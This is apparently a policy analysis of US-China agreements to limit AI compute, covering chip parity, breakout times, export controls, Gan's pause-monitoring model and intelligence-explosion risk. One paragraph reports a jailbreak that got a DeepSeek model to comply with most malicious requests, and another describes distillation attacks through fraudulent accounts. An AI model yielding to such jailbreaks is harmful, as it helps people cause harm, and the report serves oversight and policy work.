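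### How long catching up takes

If the leading state stays frozen at 10 million chips and the lagging state doubles its stock every year from 1 million, they reach parity in about 3.3 years. The general formula is:

years to parity = log(starting ratio) ÷ log(lagging state's yearly growth factor ÷ leading state's yearly growth factor)

A ratio of 10 and growth factors of 2 and 1 give log 10 ÷ log 2, or 3.3. The following table shows the intermediate stages, assuming the same forbidden training run as before and constant algorithms.

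| Years after signing | Lagging state's chips | Leading state's advantage | Lagging state's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10 to 1 | 289 days |
| 1 | 2 million | 5 to 1 | 145 days |
| 2 | 4 million | 2.5 to 1 | 72 days |
| 3 | 8 million | 1.25 to 1 | 36 days |
| 3.3 | 10 million | 1 to 1 | 29 days |

The leading state loses its 90 days of warning after 20 months, halfway through the buildup to parity, when the lagging state passes the threshold of about 3.2 million chips. By then, the parties need a much faster way to detect and stop a violation, such as mutually assured compute destruction.

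The wait for parity depends much more on growth rates than on the starting gap. Starting from 7.5 to 1, the estimate for the end of 2025, shortens the wait only to 2.9 years. With the original starting gap, the wait is 5.7 years if the lagging state grows by half each year instead of doubling, and 8 years if the lagging state doubles but the leading state may also grow by half each year. If both can double every year, they never reach parity, because an equal limit on growth, though it looks fair, preserves the ratio between them.

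Better algorithms would make the buildup more dangerous. If the computing needed for the forbidden run fell threefold each year, it would be about 38 times smaller after 3.3 years, and either state could finish the run in about 18 hours. A leveling-up agreement therefore has to slow algorithmic progress much more than it has slowed so far, or set a common level far below 10 million.

### Exports or domestic production

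The lagging state in the example needs 1 million new chips in the first year, 2 million in the second, 4 million in the third and 2 million in the last four months. Foreign suppliers could meet that demand, since even the busiest year would take less than a third of the roughly 13 million chips that the world added in 2025. If the leading state had stopped expanding, its chip companies would also be looking for other customers. All 9 million chips would cost about $280 billion at about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, the price implied by the 2025 draft agreement's figure for a 16-chip cluster.

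China could not yet make that many itself. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 to 800,000 Ascend chips, or about 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents if all were the 910C. If production doubled each year, it would total 9 million H100-equivalents in four years starting from the higher figure, or in about six starting from the lower. Production would have to keep growing for most of that time because chips wear out. If they last five years, maintaining a stock of 10 million takes 2 million new ones a year. Constant production of 600,000 a year would never support a stock of more than 3 million.

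Either the US or the Chinese government can stop exports of American AI chips to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them from domestic subsidies. *Back to the Future*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the same conflict over earlier sales of Nvidia's H20. The Trump administration hoped to keep China dependent on American AI technology, while Beijing wanted to become self-reliant and had sped up that effort because of American export controls. Taiwan also has some say, since TSMC makes the chips.

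Stopping China's domestic chip production is mainly up to Beijing. The United States and its allies can slow it by withholding equipment and memory, but that influence may not last. According to an article quoted in the AI Futures Project discussion, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had completed a Chinese prototype of the company's most advanced type of lithography machine in 2025. The prototype had not yet made working chips, which the government was targeting for 2028. Under Plan A's joint control, American auditors would monitor Chinese factories, but China could expel them and keep the factories running.

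Smuggling is a third source, which Washington has tried and failed to stop. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and concludes that the true number is likely higher. If the lagging state's declaration of 1 million chips left out a third of its stock, roughly the smuggled share in Epoch AI's median estimate for China, it would start with 1.5 million and reach parity about seven months early.

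The leading state would probably prefer exports, because it could deliver chips in installments and stop if it found a violation. It could not recall chips already delivered, though it might be able to switch them off remotely if they had reliable built-in controls. The lagging state has good reason to fear this arrangement. After 20 months, when its breakout time falls to 90 days, the leading state has a strong incentive to find an excuse to end deliveries. If it did, the lagging state would be left with about 3.2 million aging chips, still at a disadvantage of 3 to 1. China is therefore likely to insist on expanding its own factories alongside any imports, even if they make worse chips more slowly.

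## What the leading state gives up, and the case for keeping the gap

The US government could also try to keep its lead instead of leveling down or leveling up. Three recent papers argue for roughly this. They are about export controls rather than agreements to limit AI, but their arguments would also weigh against any treaty that ended in parity.

### Why the leader might refuse parity

The fullest statement of the case for keeping the gap is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers. It describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to transform the economy and the balance of power. In one, the US government has tightened export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has not tightened them and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

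Anthropic wants the leading state to keep the gap because it thinks the countries that build the most capable systems will set the rules for them. It expects the Chinese Communist Party to use such systems for repression on a scale that human enforcers could never manage, and to field new military capabilities within weeks. Anyone who believes this will want to prevent parity, whether the two states reach it by leveling up or leveling down.

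Anthropic also argues that a close race between the two countries would make AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Chinese developers already publish less about safety, and only 3 of the top 13 had released any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers applied a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but believes they will go best while the United States has a large advantage.

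McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the advantage can last, which depends mainly on Huawei. In late 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans imply a factor of 17 by the second half of 2027. Huawei's chips for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C it already sells. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, the total computing power it produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Anthropic's paper appears to cite the same figures, so it adds little independent support.

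A rough calculation suggests that the chip gap should produce a lead of about 12 to 24 months. The compute used in frontier training has grown 4.2-fold a year, so a country with a tenth of its rival's compute should match a given training run about 19 months later (log 10 ÷ log 4.2 = 1.6 years). The actual American lead of about seven months corresponds to a compute gap of only 2.3 to 1.

Anthropic blames three things for the American lead in models being smaller than the lead in chips. They are smuggled chips, data centers in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies train models on American hardware, and distillation. It describes distillation attacks in which Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic wants to close these channels so that the lead in models grows to match the lead in chips.

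Phillips-Robins and Tan, writing in AI Frontiers, take a milder position. They accept that the Trump administration will sell chips to China, and they propose limits meant to preserve the American lead. The United States would sell only chips about as good as those China can make in quantity, and would limit the number so that it keeps roughly 8 or 9 times China's compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to stop sales whenever that ratio falls below 10 to 1.

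Both rules depend on a ratio that nobody knows well. Both would permit sales at 12 to 1 but forbid them at 7 to 1, the newest estimate. Moolenaar would have intelligence agencies estimate the ratio every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies have little experience with this kind of commercial question, and that one wrong estimate would be applied to a whole year of orders.

A fixed ratio also does not protect the response window as both stocks grow. In the worked example, a ratio of 8 to 1 allows the lagging state 1.25 million chips and a breakout time of 231 days. If the leading state's stock triples to 30 million, the lagging state is allowed 3.75 million and needs only 77 days, less than the 90 that detection and response take. The leading state would finish the same run first, in under 10 days, but this is an argument for the ratio only if finishing first is safe.

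### What each route costs the leader

Private companies would bear most of the losses from a cut. In the worked example, the leading state scraps 9 million chips, which would cost about $280 billion to replace at 2025 prices. If the stock has tripled every year, the average chip is only about 11 months old, and if chips lose a fifth of their original value each year, the 9 million would still be worth around $230 billion. Matching China's estimated real stock at the end of 2025 would have meant scrapping about 13 million chips, which would cost around $400 billion to replace.

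In November 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue for a single quarter, most of it presumably its customers' capital spending. At that rate, $280 billion is about eight months of sales. Because the industry could replace the chips within a year, it is easier to imagine a state accepting the loss, but the cut would also be easier to undo. Buildings, power contracts and lost customers would add to the bill. Delay would too, because if both stocks triple before the two governments sign, the leading state has to scrap 27 million chips instead of 9 million. That is a reason to freeze both stocks early, even if the cut comes later.

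The government would have to compensate the owners or expect them to fight the treaty in Congress and the courts. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, though lawyers could argue over whether an order to switch chips off counts as a taking. Google would have one of the largest claims, because it alone holds more than twice the computing capacity the whole country could keep after a cut to China's estimated level. AI companies that rent capacity would also want compensation, as would the banks that financed it. Nvidia would lose future sales rather than property, so its legal claim would be weaker, but it could still lobby.

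A permitted buildup destroys nothing and might make money. If the lagging state bought all 9 million chips from American companies, those companies would take in $280 billion, the same amount that a cut would destroy. The US government would collect about $70 billion of that revenue at the 25% rate that Trump set for H200 sales.

The leading state loses its relative advantage, and nobody can claim compensation for that because nobody owns it. The two routes divide American industry. Chip designers have strong reasons to oppose a cut and to welcome a buildup that relies on exports. AI developers would also dislike a cut, but a buildup would equip their foreign competitors, and Anthropic's paper shows that at least one developer opposes this.

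The advantage might take some time to disappear. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, and cites a Goldman Sachs projection that they will spend nine times as much by 2027. But McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to the shortage of chips, so that spending would probably jump if a treaty allowed large imports.

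### Concessions that are hard to take back

Either route requires the leading state to give up something it cannot easily recover, in return for something the lagging state can withdraw at any time. If it levels down by scrapping chips, it has to wait for factories to replace them. Leveling up by exporting chips is a bigger problem because the chips are in the other country and stay useful for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that China imported before Washington updated its controls in 2023.

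Inspections, on the other hand, require the lagging state's continued cooperation. It could cooperate until the last American chip was scrapped or the last shipment arrived, then send the inspectors home. A leading state that expects this will turn down an agreement even if both sides would gain from keeping it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

The lagging state faces a similar problem, since the leading state could halt deliveries halfway. Inspections are not entirely reversible either. Inspectors still know where a country keeps its chips after the inspections end, and its rival could use that knowledge to plan sabotage.

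Negotiators can reduce the problem by dividing the concession into batches. The leading state scraps or exports one batch, the lagging state opens more of its sites, and the leading state gives up the next batch only once the inspectors are satisfied. If the lagging state stops cooperating after the first batch, the leading state has lost that batch instead of all 9 million chips. The table shows the worked example for both states with five equal batches of 1.8 million chips.

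| Batches completed | Leading state's advantage during a cut | Leading state's breakout time during a cut | Leading state's advantage during a buildup | Lagging state's breakout time during a buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 | 29 days | 10 to 1 | 289 days |
| 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 35 days | 3.6 to 1 | 103 days |
| 2 | 6.4 to 1 | 45 days | 2.2 to 1 | 63 days |
| 3 | 4.6 to 1 | 63 days | 1.6 to 1 | 45 days |
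| 4 | 2.8 to 1 | 103 days | 1.2 to 1 | 35 days |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 289 days | 1 to 1 | 29 days |

Working in batches protects the leading state much better during a cut than during a buildup. After the first batch of a cut, it is still ahead by 8.2 to 1, within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept for the sake of chip sales alone. It can find out whether the inspections work while giving up little of its advantage. The first batch of a buildup shrinks the advantage to 3.6 to 1, and the second leaves the leading state with only 63 days of warning. To keep a similar lead, a buildup would have to start with much smaller deliveries. About 110,000 chips would bring the ratio to 9 to 1, and 250,000 would bring it to 8 to 1.

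For the same reason, the lagging state would like the cut less. It would open sites to inspectors through the first three batches and still be unable to respond to a breakout in time, because the leading state's breakout time passes 90 days only with the fourth batch. It would probably ask for larger cuts at the start, or open its own sites just as gradually.

No schedule helps after the final batch, because the leading state then has nothing left to withhold. If both sides foresee this, the lagging state may plan to cooperate only until then. The agreement therefore needs some benefit that continues afterward.

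If the lagging state builds up with imported chips, the leading state already has a source of pressure, because it can withhold replacements. This would work slowly, since a stock of chips that last five years would shrink by only about a fifth in a year, and it would stop working once China could make enough chips itself. If the leading state cuts its own stock instead, it could threaten to rebuild. That threat depends on working factories, so a treaty that also dismantled the chip industry would weaken it. The leading state could also store each batch of chips and destroy it only after the next round of inspections, which would delay the permanent loss but not prevent it.

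### The sale of H200s in 2026

In 2026 the United States was willing to give up part of its lead by selling advanced chips to China without asking for any safety concession in return, which gives some idea of how much its government values that lead. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licenses for such sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, they consider each application for the H200 and for chips of similar or lower performance on its merits.

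The exporter must certify that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. It must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them, and that the buyer screens the people who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and controls on military uses still apply. These conditions protect American supply and security, but they don't require China to limit its AI development or let foreign inspectors count its chips.

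Phillips-Robins and Tan say the rule could allow the sale of as many as 2 million chips. In the worked example, those chips would triple the lagging state's stock and leave the leading state only six days to spare. The government's 25% share of the revenue would be about $15 billion if each chip sold for around $31,000.

The rule suggests that Washington will trade some of its margin for commercial benefits. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But the rule is weak evidence about what Washington would want in exchange for parity, because officials did not see the sale as giving up warning time for money, and without a treaty there was no response window to protect.

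China seems to have bought far fewer chips than the rule allowed. According to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of its licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. At $31,000 each, that is under 80,000 chips, and the sales made up about 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement.

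Part of the explanation seems to be Chinese reluctance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This weakens McGuire's claim that China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, since Washington then approved a much better chip and the orders were still disappointing. China could still be holding out for something more advanced. But Phillips-Robins and Tan mention reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, so the reluctance is probably Beijing's rather than the buyers'. If so, a treaty that let China build up through imports might appeal more to Chinese companies than to the government that has to sign it.

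On November 16 the Commerce Department also tightened its controls with a new rule on foreign data centers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Data centers and chip exporters must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licenses, because the department considers those countries more likely than most to pass chips on. Some of these requirements would close the route through Southeast Asia that Anthropic complained about.

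Strategy explains only part of the sequence. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales. The November rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive stepped down in a scandal involving a Chinese business associate. But Bessent said afterward that China could still buy the H200 under license and nothing better. Throughout, the American government kept the power to decide how many chips China could buy and how good they could be. It would give up much of that power under a treaty that entitled China to build up.

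### What a lead is worth if the race is dangerous

The case for staying ahead depends on a lead making the leading state safer. A lead does not do this if the main danger is an AI system that humans cannot control, because building such a system a year before a rival would bring the same catastrophe a year earlier.

A lead could still help if the leading state used the time to slow down and work on safety. Anthropic says a lead would give democracies room to set rules, but in its favorable scenario American companies spend 2028 releasing much more capable models. A larger lead over China would also do little to reduce competition among those companies. The United States could use a 24-month lead for 24 months of caution only if somebody could make all the American companies comply.

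Anthropic's warning about neck-and-neck competition applies more to parity without limits than to parity under a treaty. Equal rivals have reason to rush when each can gain by getting ahead. A treaty that bans the dangerous systems and leaves each side time to stop a violation is supposed to remove that gain. But if the parties set the common level of breakout capacity too high for anyone to respond in time, the warning applies just as much under the treaty.

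ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply, lists seven assumptions as unfounded. The first is that AI will become transformative within about two years, so only actions in that window matter. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the date as 2026 or 2027, and the company now says 2028. A shift of a year or so isn't evidence that progress is slow, but it matters for policy. Export controls need only outlast China's present difficulties if they have to preserve a lead for two years, but if they have to preserve it for ten, they must also remain effective despite whatever factories China builds in the meantime.

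Recent diplomacy fits the idea that the trailing side has more reason to want an agreement. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A government can call for cooperation in public without giving up much, so Xi's appeal doesn't show that China would accept inspectors.

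Still, the lead gives the United States something to bargain with. It could ask for early and intrusive inspections in return for a path to parity, which China values and only the United States can offer quickly. Anthropic may be right that talks go best from a position of strength, but strength helps with this bargain only if the United States is willing to give some of it up. If China refuses to sign anything that leaves it permanently second, as Goldstein and Salib argue, a United States that insists on keeping its whole lead will probably get no limits on Chinese AI.

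The best time to make the offer depends on whether the gap is widening. If it is, as McGuire and Anthropic believe, the United States can wait without losing bargaining power, but by then the AI systems it wants to limit will be more capable and a cut will mean giving up more. If China is gaining ground, the United States could get better terms now than later.

### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

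By late 2026 the two governments had begun to discuss AI risks but had not announced talks on limiting chip stocks. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

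On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

At the Shenzhen meeting, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC, in an interview that AsiaOne carried, that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

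A staged agreement might start with small steps such as an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods, since neither requires giving up any chips. A declaration of chip stocks would be a natural but much harder next step. It would show how many smuggled chips China has and give both governments their first reliable figure for the gap. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the future of their tariff truce among the unresolved issues.

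## How the agreed level changes total risk

The United States and China could reach parity with 1 million chips each or with 100 million each. The higher level would be equally fair but less safe, because a state could break out using any chips it keeps. The closest thing to a formal test is Gan's model of a pause in AI development, published in November 2026. It calculates how quickly a lagging state could catch up with a paused leader as the gap in their computing power narrows, but it doesn't compare leveling up with leveling down.

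### How quickly a cheater catches up

In the model, both states move along a scale of AI capability, where 0 represents a system that automates machine learning engineering and 1 represents a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading state takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. The lagging state starts six months behind.

The lagging state makes progress through its own research and through diffusion. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot when the gap is wide and very little when the gap is narrow. Suppose that both states agree to pause and the lagging state secretly continues. If *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share that diffusion closes each month, then:

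speed of catching up = a + δG

If *a* stays constant, the gap reaches zero after:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

Here *G₀* is the gap when the leading state stops, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the lagging state's own research at that moment. For example, if *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the lagging state's progress at first. If diffusion also closes 13% of the gap each month, catching up takes ln 4.9 ÷ 0.13, or about 12 months. A six-month lead therefore takes about twice that long to close, because the lagging state soon runs out of things to learn from a rival that has stopped and has to do the rest of the research itself.

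The full model lets research speed up as AI systems improve and compute grows. It assumes compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Catching up takes 12.0 months if the lagging state cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The capability gap is the same each time, but a secret program that starts later has more chips.

### What monitoring has to achieve

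Gan then asks whether the two states would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. A state scores 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other side advances. If monitoring exposes a breakout in time, both states go back to racing.

A state considering cheating therefore compares a certain payoff of 2.5 with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if it is exposed. The gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches about 32%. That is a low standard, because a state that cheats anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would pay for in this example.

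The less time a cheater needs, the more monitoring it takes to reach the same 32%. Each state gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each state at most 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, catching up must therefore take at least 6.9 months. It takes 12.0 months at the start of the pause and drops below 6.9 after 18.9 months, when the agreement stops being worth its cost.

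These inputs are illustrative. Gan chose the scores and the price of monitoring without data on how governments value such outcomes, and took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments. How long the agreement lasts is sensitive to these inputs. A two-month delay in responding ends it in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends it to at least month 31.8, and doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start. The model is more useful for showing which changes help or hurt than for predicting how long a treaty would last.

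In the model, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A mutual pause in which safety research continues reduces this to 27% if it lasts 12 months and 7% if it lasts 24. However, these figures assume that the first state to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If both programs run to completion instead, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

### When the lagging state has more chips

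Gan also tests what happens when the lagging state has more computing power but stays six months behind in capability. Gan compares the states by research capacity, which is how much research their compute can support. In the model, quadrupling compute only doubles research capacity, so a state with a quarter of the leader's chips has half the leader's research capacity. The table uses this relationship to convert Gan's figures back into chips.

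| Lagging state's research capacity, as a share of the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's chips | Time to catch up at the start | Monitoring needed, compared with the first row | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 12.0 months | 1 | month 18.9 |
| 27% | 7% | 9.1 months | 1.3 times | month 8.0 |
| 42% | 18% | 7.6 months | 1.6 times | month 2.5 |
| 71% | 50% | 6.0 months | 2 times | cannot start |
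| 100% | 100% | 4.4 months | 2.7 times | cannot start |

In Gan's model, a lagging state with as much research capacity as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it requires about 2.7 times the monitoring in the first row, and neither state would pay for that much at the assumed price. At half the price, the minimum catch-up time falls to about 3.4 months, so an agreement can start. It wouldn't last long, because by Gan's equations, catching up would take less than 3.4 months once the pause had run for about five months.

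The lagging state in the first row is much weaker than China. Its research capacity matches what 1.7% of the leader's chips would provide, a gap of nearly 60 to 1. If the gap were 10 to 1, the same equations would give a catch-up time of about 8.6 months. Leveling up from there would roughly halve the time to respond, a smaller loss than the fall from 12.0 to 4.4 months but still a large one.

The states might also become equal in the quality of their AI, which Plan A would encourage by making companies publish their research. This kind of parity is manageable only if small leads don't matter much, because if two equal states pause and one secretly continues, it takes the lead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter this. If a cheater needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4 at the baseline price. If nine months'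 progress is enough, it can last until month 5.7, and if six months' is enough, it can't start.

An agreement also ends sooner when compute grows faster. In the main example, it ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9 if compute doubles every three months rather than every six. This matters for leveling up because the lagging state must keep adding chips until it reaches parity. In the earlier buildup example, the lagging state's chip stock doubles only once a year, so the time to respond would shrink more slowly than in Gan's model. A freeze would stop this effect, because in the model catch-up time falls during a pause only when compute grows.

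### What a cut does to research speed

If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a state that gives up nine tenths of its chips would see its research slow by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10). A single training run would take ten times as long. This is a rough calculation, because Gan does not model a cut in chips.

In the worked example, a tenfold cut in chips lengthens the leading state's breakout from 29 days to 289, assuming the state already knows how to build the forbidden system and only has to train it. If it still has months of research to do, the same cut lengthens breakout by less than tenfold, presumably because researchers with fewer chips drop their least promising experiments first and some of their work doesn't need chips at all.

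The next table applies Gan's equations to the worked example. None of the table's figures appear in the paper. The table keeps the lagging state six months behind at the start and holds diffusion in every row at the level that let that state keep pace before the pause. The last column shows how long the leading state would need to gain a head start that takes 12 months with its present chips.

| Chips held by the leading and lagging states | Lagging state's time to catch up | Leading state's time to gain the head start |
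|---|---|---|
| 10 million and 1 million | 8.6 months | 12 months |
| 1 million each | 8.6 months | 25 months |
| 3 million each | 6.0 months | 18 months |
| 10 million each | 3.9 months | 12 months |

Leveling down to 1 million leaves the lagging state's catch-up time unchanged because its stock stays the same, but it doubles that state's warning of an American breakout. The increase is less than 3.2 times because compute in the model continues to double every six months after the cut. Leveling up leaves the American breakout as fast as before and cuts the leading state's warning by more than half. The catch-up time in the last row is 3.9 months instead of Gan's 4.4 because the lagging state still benefits from diffusion.

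At the baseline price of monitoring, which requires 6.9 months, an agreement can start with the present gap or with 1 million chips each, but not with 3 million or 10 million each. At half that price, it can start in all four cases, though only barely with 10 million each.

A freeze would add to the advantage of a low level. If neither state may add chips after signing, the catch-up time at 1 million chips each rises to about 10.5 months and stays there as long as algorithms and diffusion don't change. At 10 million each, it is only about 4.3 months.

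### Dry tinder

Gan's model is mainly about keeping an agreement going. Tom Davidson of Forethought is more worried that after an agreement fails, the compute accumulated under it will speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The structures may help, but if the fire gets in, they will make it spread much faster.

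Under Plan A, compute would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

On a podcast from Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Kokotajlo made a lower guess, that ten times as much compute would make research about three times faster. This is close to the square root relationship that Gan assumes, though neither figure was measured. At that rate, the year shrinks less, to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo suggested about a month for 2033. All of these periods are shorter than the 90 days that detection and response take in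 the worked example.

Some research may not speed up this much however many chips there are. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's essay pointed out that if an experiment takes a week, researchers have to wait a week to use its results. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to find a way around nearly every such delay immediately. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of less than a day, but a weaker objection to a year becoming a month or two, which leaves time for some slow experiments.

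In addition to its chips, a state that broke the agreement could start using every published algorithm that governments had forbidden as too dangerous. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and software for a rapid intelligence explosion would also grow during the 2030s, and one of them might be enough to start a race.

How much a failed agreement could add to total risk depends on how dangerous AI would have been without any agreement. As Forethought notes, if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of causing human extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the default risk were 10%, a failed agreement could raise it a great deal.

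Whether an agreement with a large buildup lowers total risk can depend on how high the risk is without one. Suppose such an agreement has a 50% chance of failing, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it holds. If the risk is 80% without an agreement and 95% after a failed one, the agreement reduces the overall risk from 80% to 50%. If the risk is 10% without an agreement and 60% after a failed one, the agreement raises it from 10% to about 33%. In the second case, the agreement would reduce risk only if its chance of failing were below about 9%. Someone who thinks the present race is very dangerous can therefore accept a buildup that someone who thinks it is less dangerous should reject.

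The effect of the agreed level also depends on whether a shortage of compute would limit an intelligence explosion. If today's chips are enough for one, adding more makes it faster but doesn't create the danger. If they are too few, AI research would speed up for a while and then stall, and the default risk would be fairly low. A hundredfold buildup could then enable an explosion that would not otherwise happen. Davidson's argument is strongest in that case. If slow experiments are the main limit instead, neither a buildup nor a cut would change the speed much.

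Another commenter on the forum copy doubted that current AI systems are close to an intelligence explosion, arguing that they learn deep skills too slowly. But the commenter considered the buildup of chips dangerous, because somebody might discover a better method at an unpredictable time, with a huge supply of chips ready to run it. On this view, governments should worry more about the number of chips than about the abilities of today's models.

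These arguments are against growth, not parity. If the lagging state builds up to 10 million chips while the leading state stays at 10 million, a race led by the United States would be no faster than before the agreement, but China could race at the same speed. Leveling down to 1 million each would slow both states' research to about a third of the leading state's present speed. Plan A lets both stocks grow far beyond the leading state's starting level, so Davidson's figures of 25-fold and higher apply to it but not to every form of leveling up.

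### The reply from Plan A's creators

The AI Futures Project largely accepts that a buildup would make a later race faster. Its proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without it but would be riskier. He also thought it plausible that two countries in conflict would fire missiles at each other's data centers even if no agreement provided for it.

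The safeguard is a good answer if it works, but it makes the safety of a large common stock depend on a threat that governments may be unwilling to carry out. Gan's model offers a way to examine a milder version of the problem, in which the response to cheating is to resume racing. A state will resume racing only if that is better for it than waiting while the cheater advances. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one state advances and 40% if both do, and racing is the better choice for the other state.

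If the buildup made a race more dangerous, the choice could change. With Gan's other inputs held fixed, resuming the race stops being worthwhile once its risk exceeds about 53%. A potential cheater would know this and wouldn't believe the threat to race, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Below that point, a riskier race makes cheating easier to deter, because both states have more to lose if the agreement fails. At a risk of 50%, for instance, the minimum catch-up time falls from 6.9 months to about 4.9.

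Gan finds the same problem with the model's own estimate of the danger, an 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. At that risk, the leading state would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond isn't believable. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. At the baseline price, an agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, the states would need some other reason to comply.

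### Breakouts and first strikes when stocks are unequal

Keeping the present gap would hold the world's total lower than leveling up would, which is an advantage if large equal stocks are dangerous. It would also give the leading state plenty of warning. But the leading state may be tempted to break out because the lagging state could not respond in time, and the temptation grows if its leaders expect the agreement to collapse anyway.

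The lagging state would have to plan for the leading state breaking out first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China would not want the United States to have superintelligence even six months before China did, and told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear the United States would use it to undermine their governments. The lagging state can't win a race it enters late. If it thinks the leader is about to break out, sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centers early may look like its best option, even though it could be wrong about the breakout.

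The leading state might also attack first to preserve its advantage. Kokotajlo described to Lawfare one alternative to a deal in which the United States slows China's AI program against China's will. The mildest version relies on strict export controls, and the more aggressive ones involve cyber sabotage or military strikes.

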